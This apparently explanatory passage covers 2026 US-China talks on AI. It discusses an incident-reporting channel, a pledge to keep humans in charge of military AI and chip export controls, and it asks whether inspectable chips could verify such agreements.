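Public accounts of the talks between the United States and China do not mention verification hardware. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two sides would meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent said they expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command, and had agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Shortly before the leaders met in Shenzhen, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (VOA, 2026) reported that the channel was not yet operational. The channel would not need inspectable chips, because each state would report its own incidents.

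After the meeting, President Trump announced that he and President Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that there were no details of what they would be or how they would apply. The leaders also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Inspectable chips would do little to verify such a rule, because a record of which program ran does not show whether a person made the decision.

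Expectations for a broader agreement are low. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Researchers are still preparing for a more ambitious agreement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of shared risks.

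Export controls are changing, and they affect how easily a verifier could count chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was building up its own chip industry. As more of China's AI chips come from its own factories, the sales records of American and Taiwanese firms will cover a smaller share of them. An agreement would then also need inspectors at Chinese factories, or hidden chips would be even harder to rule out.
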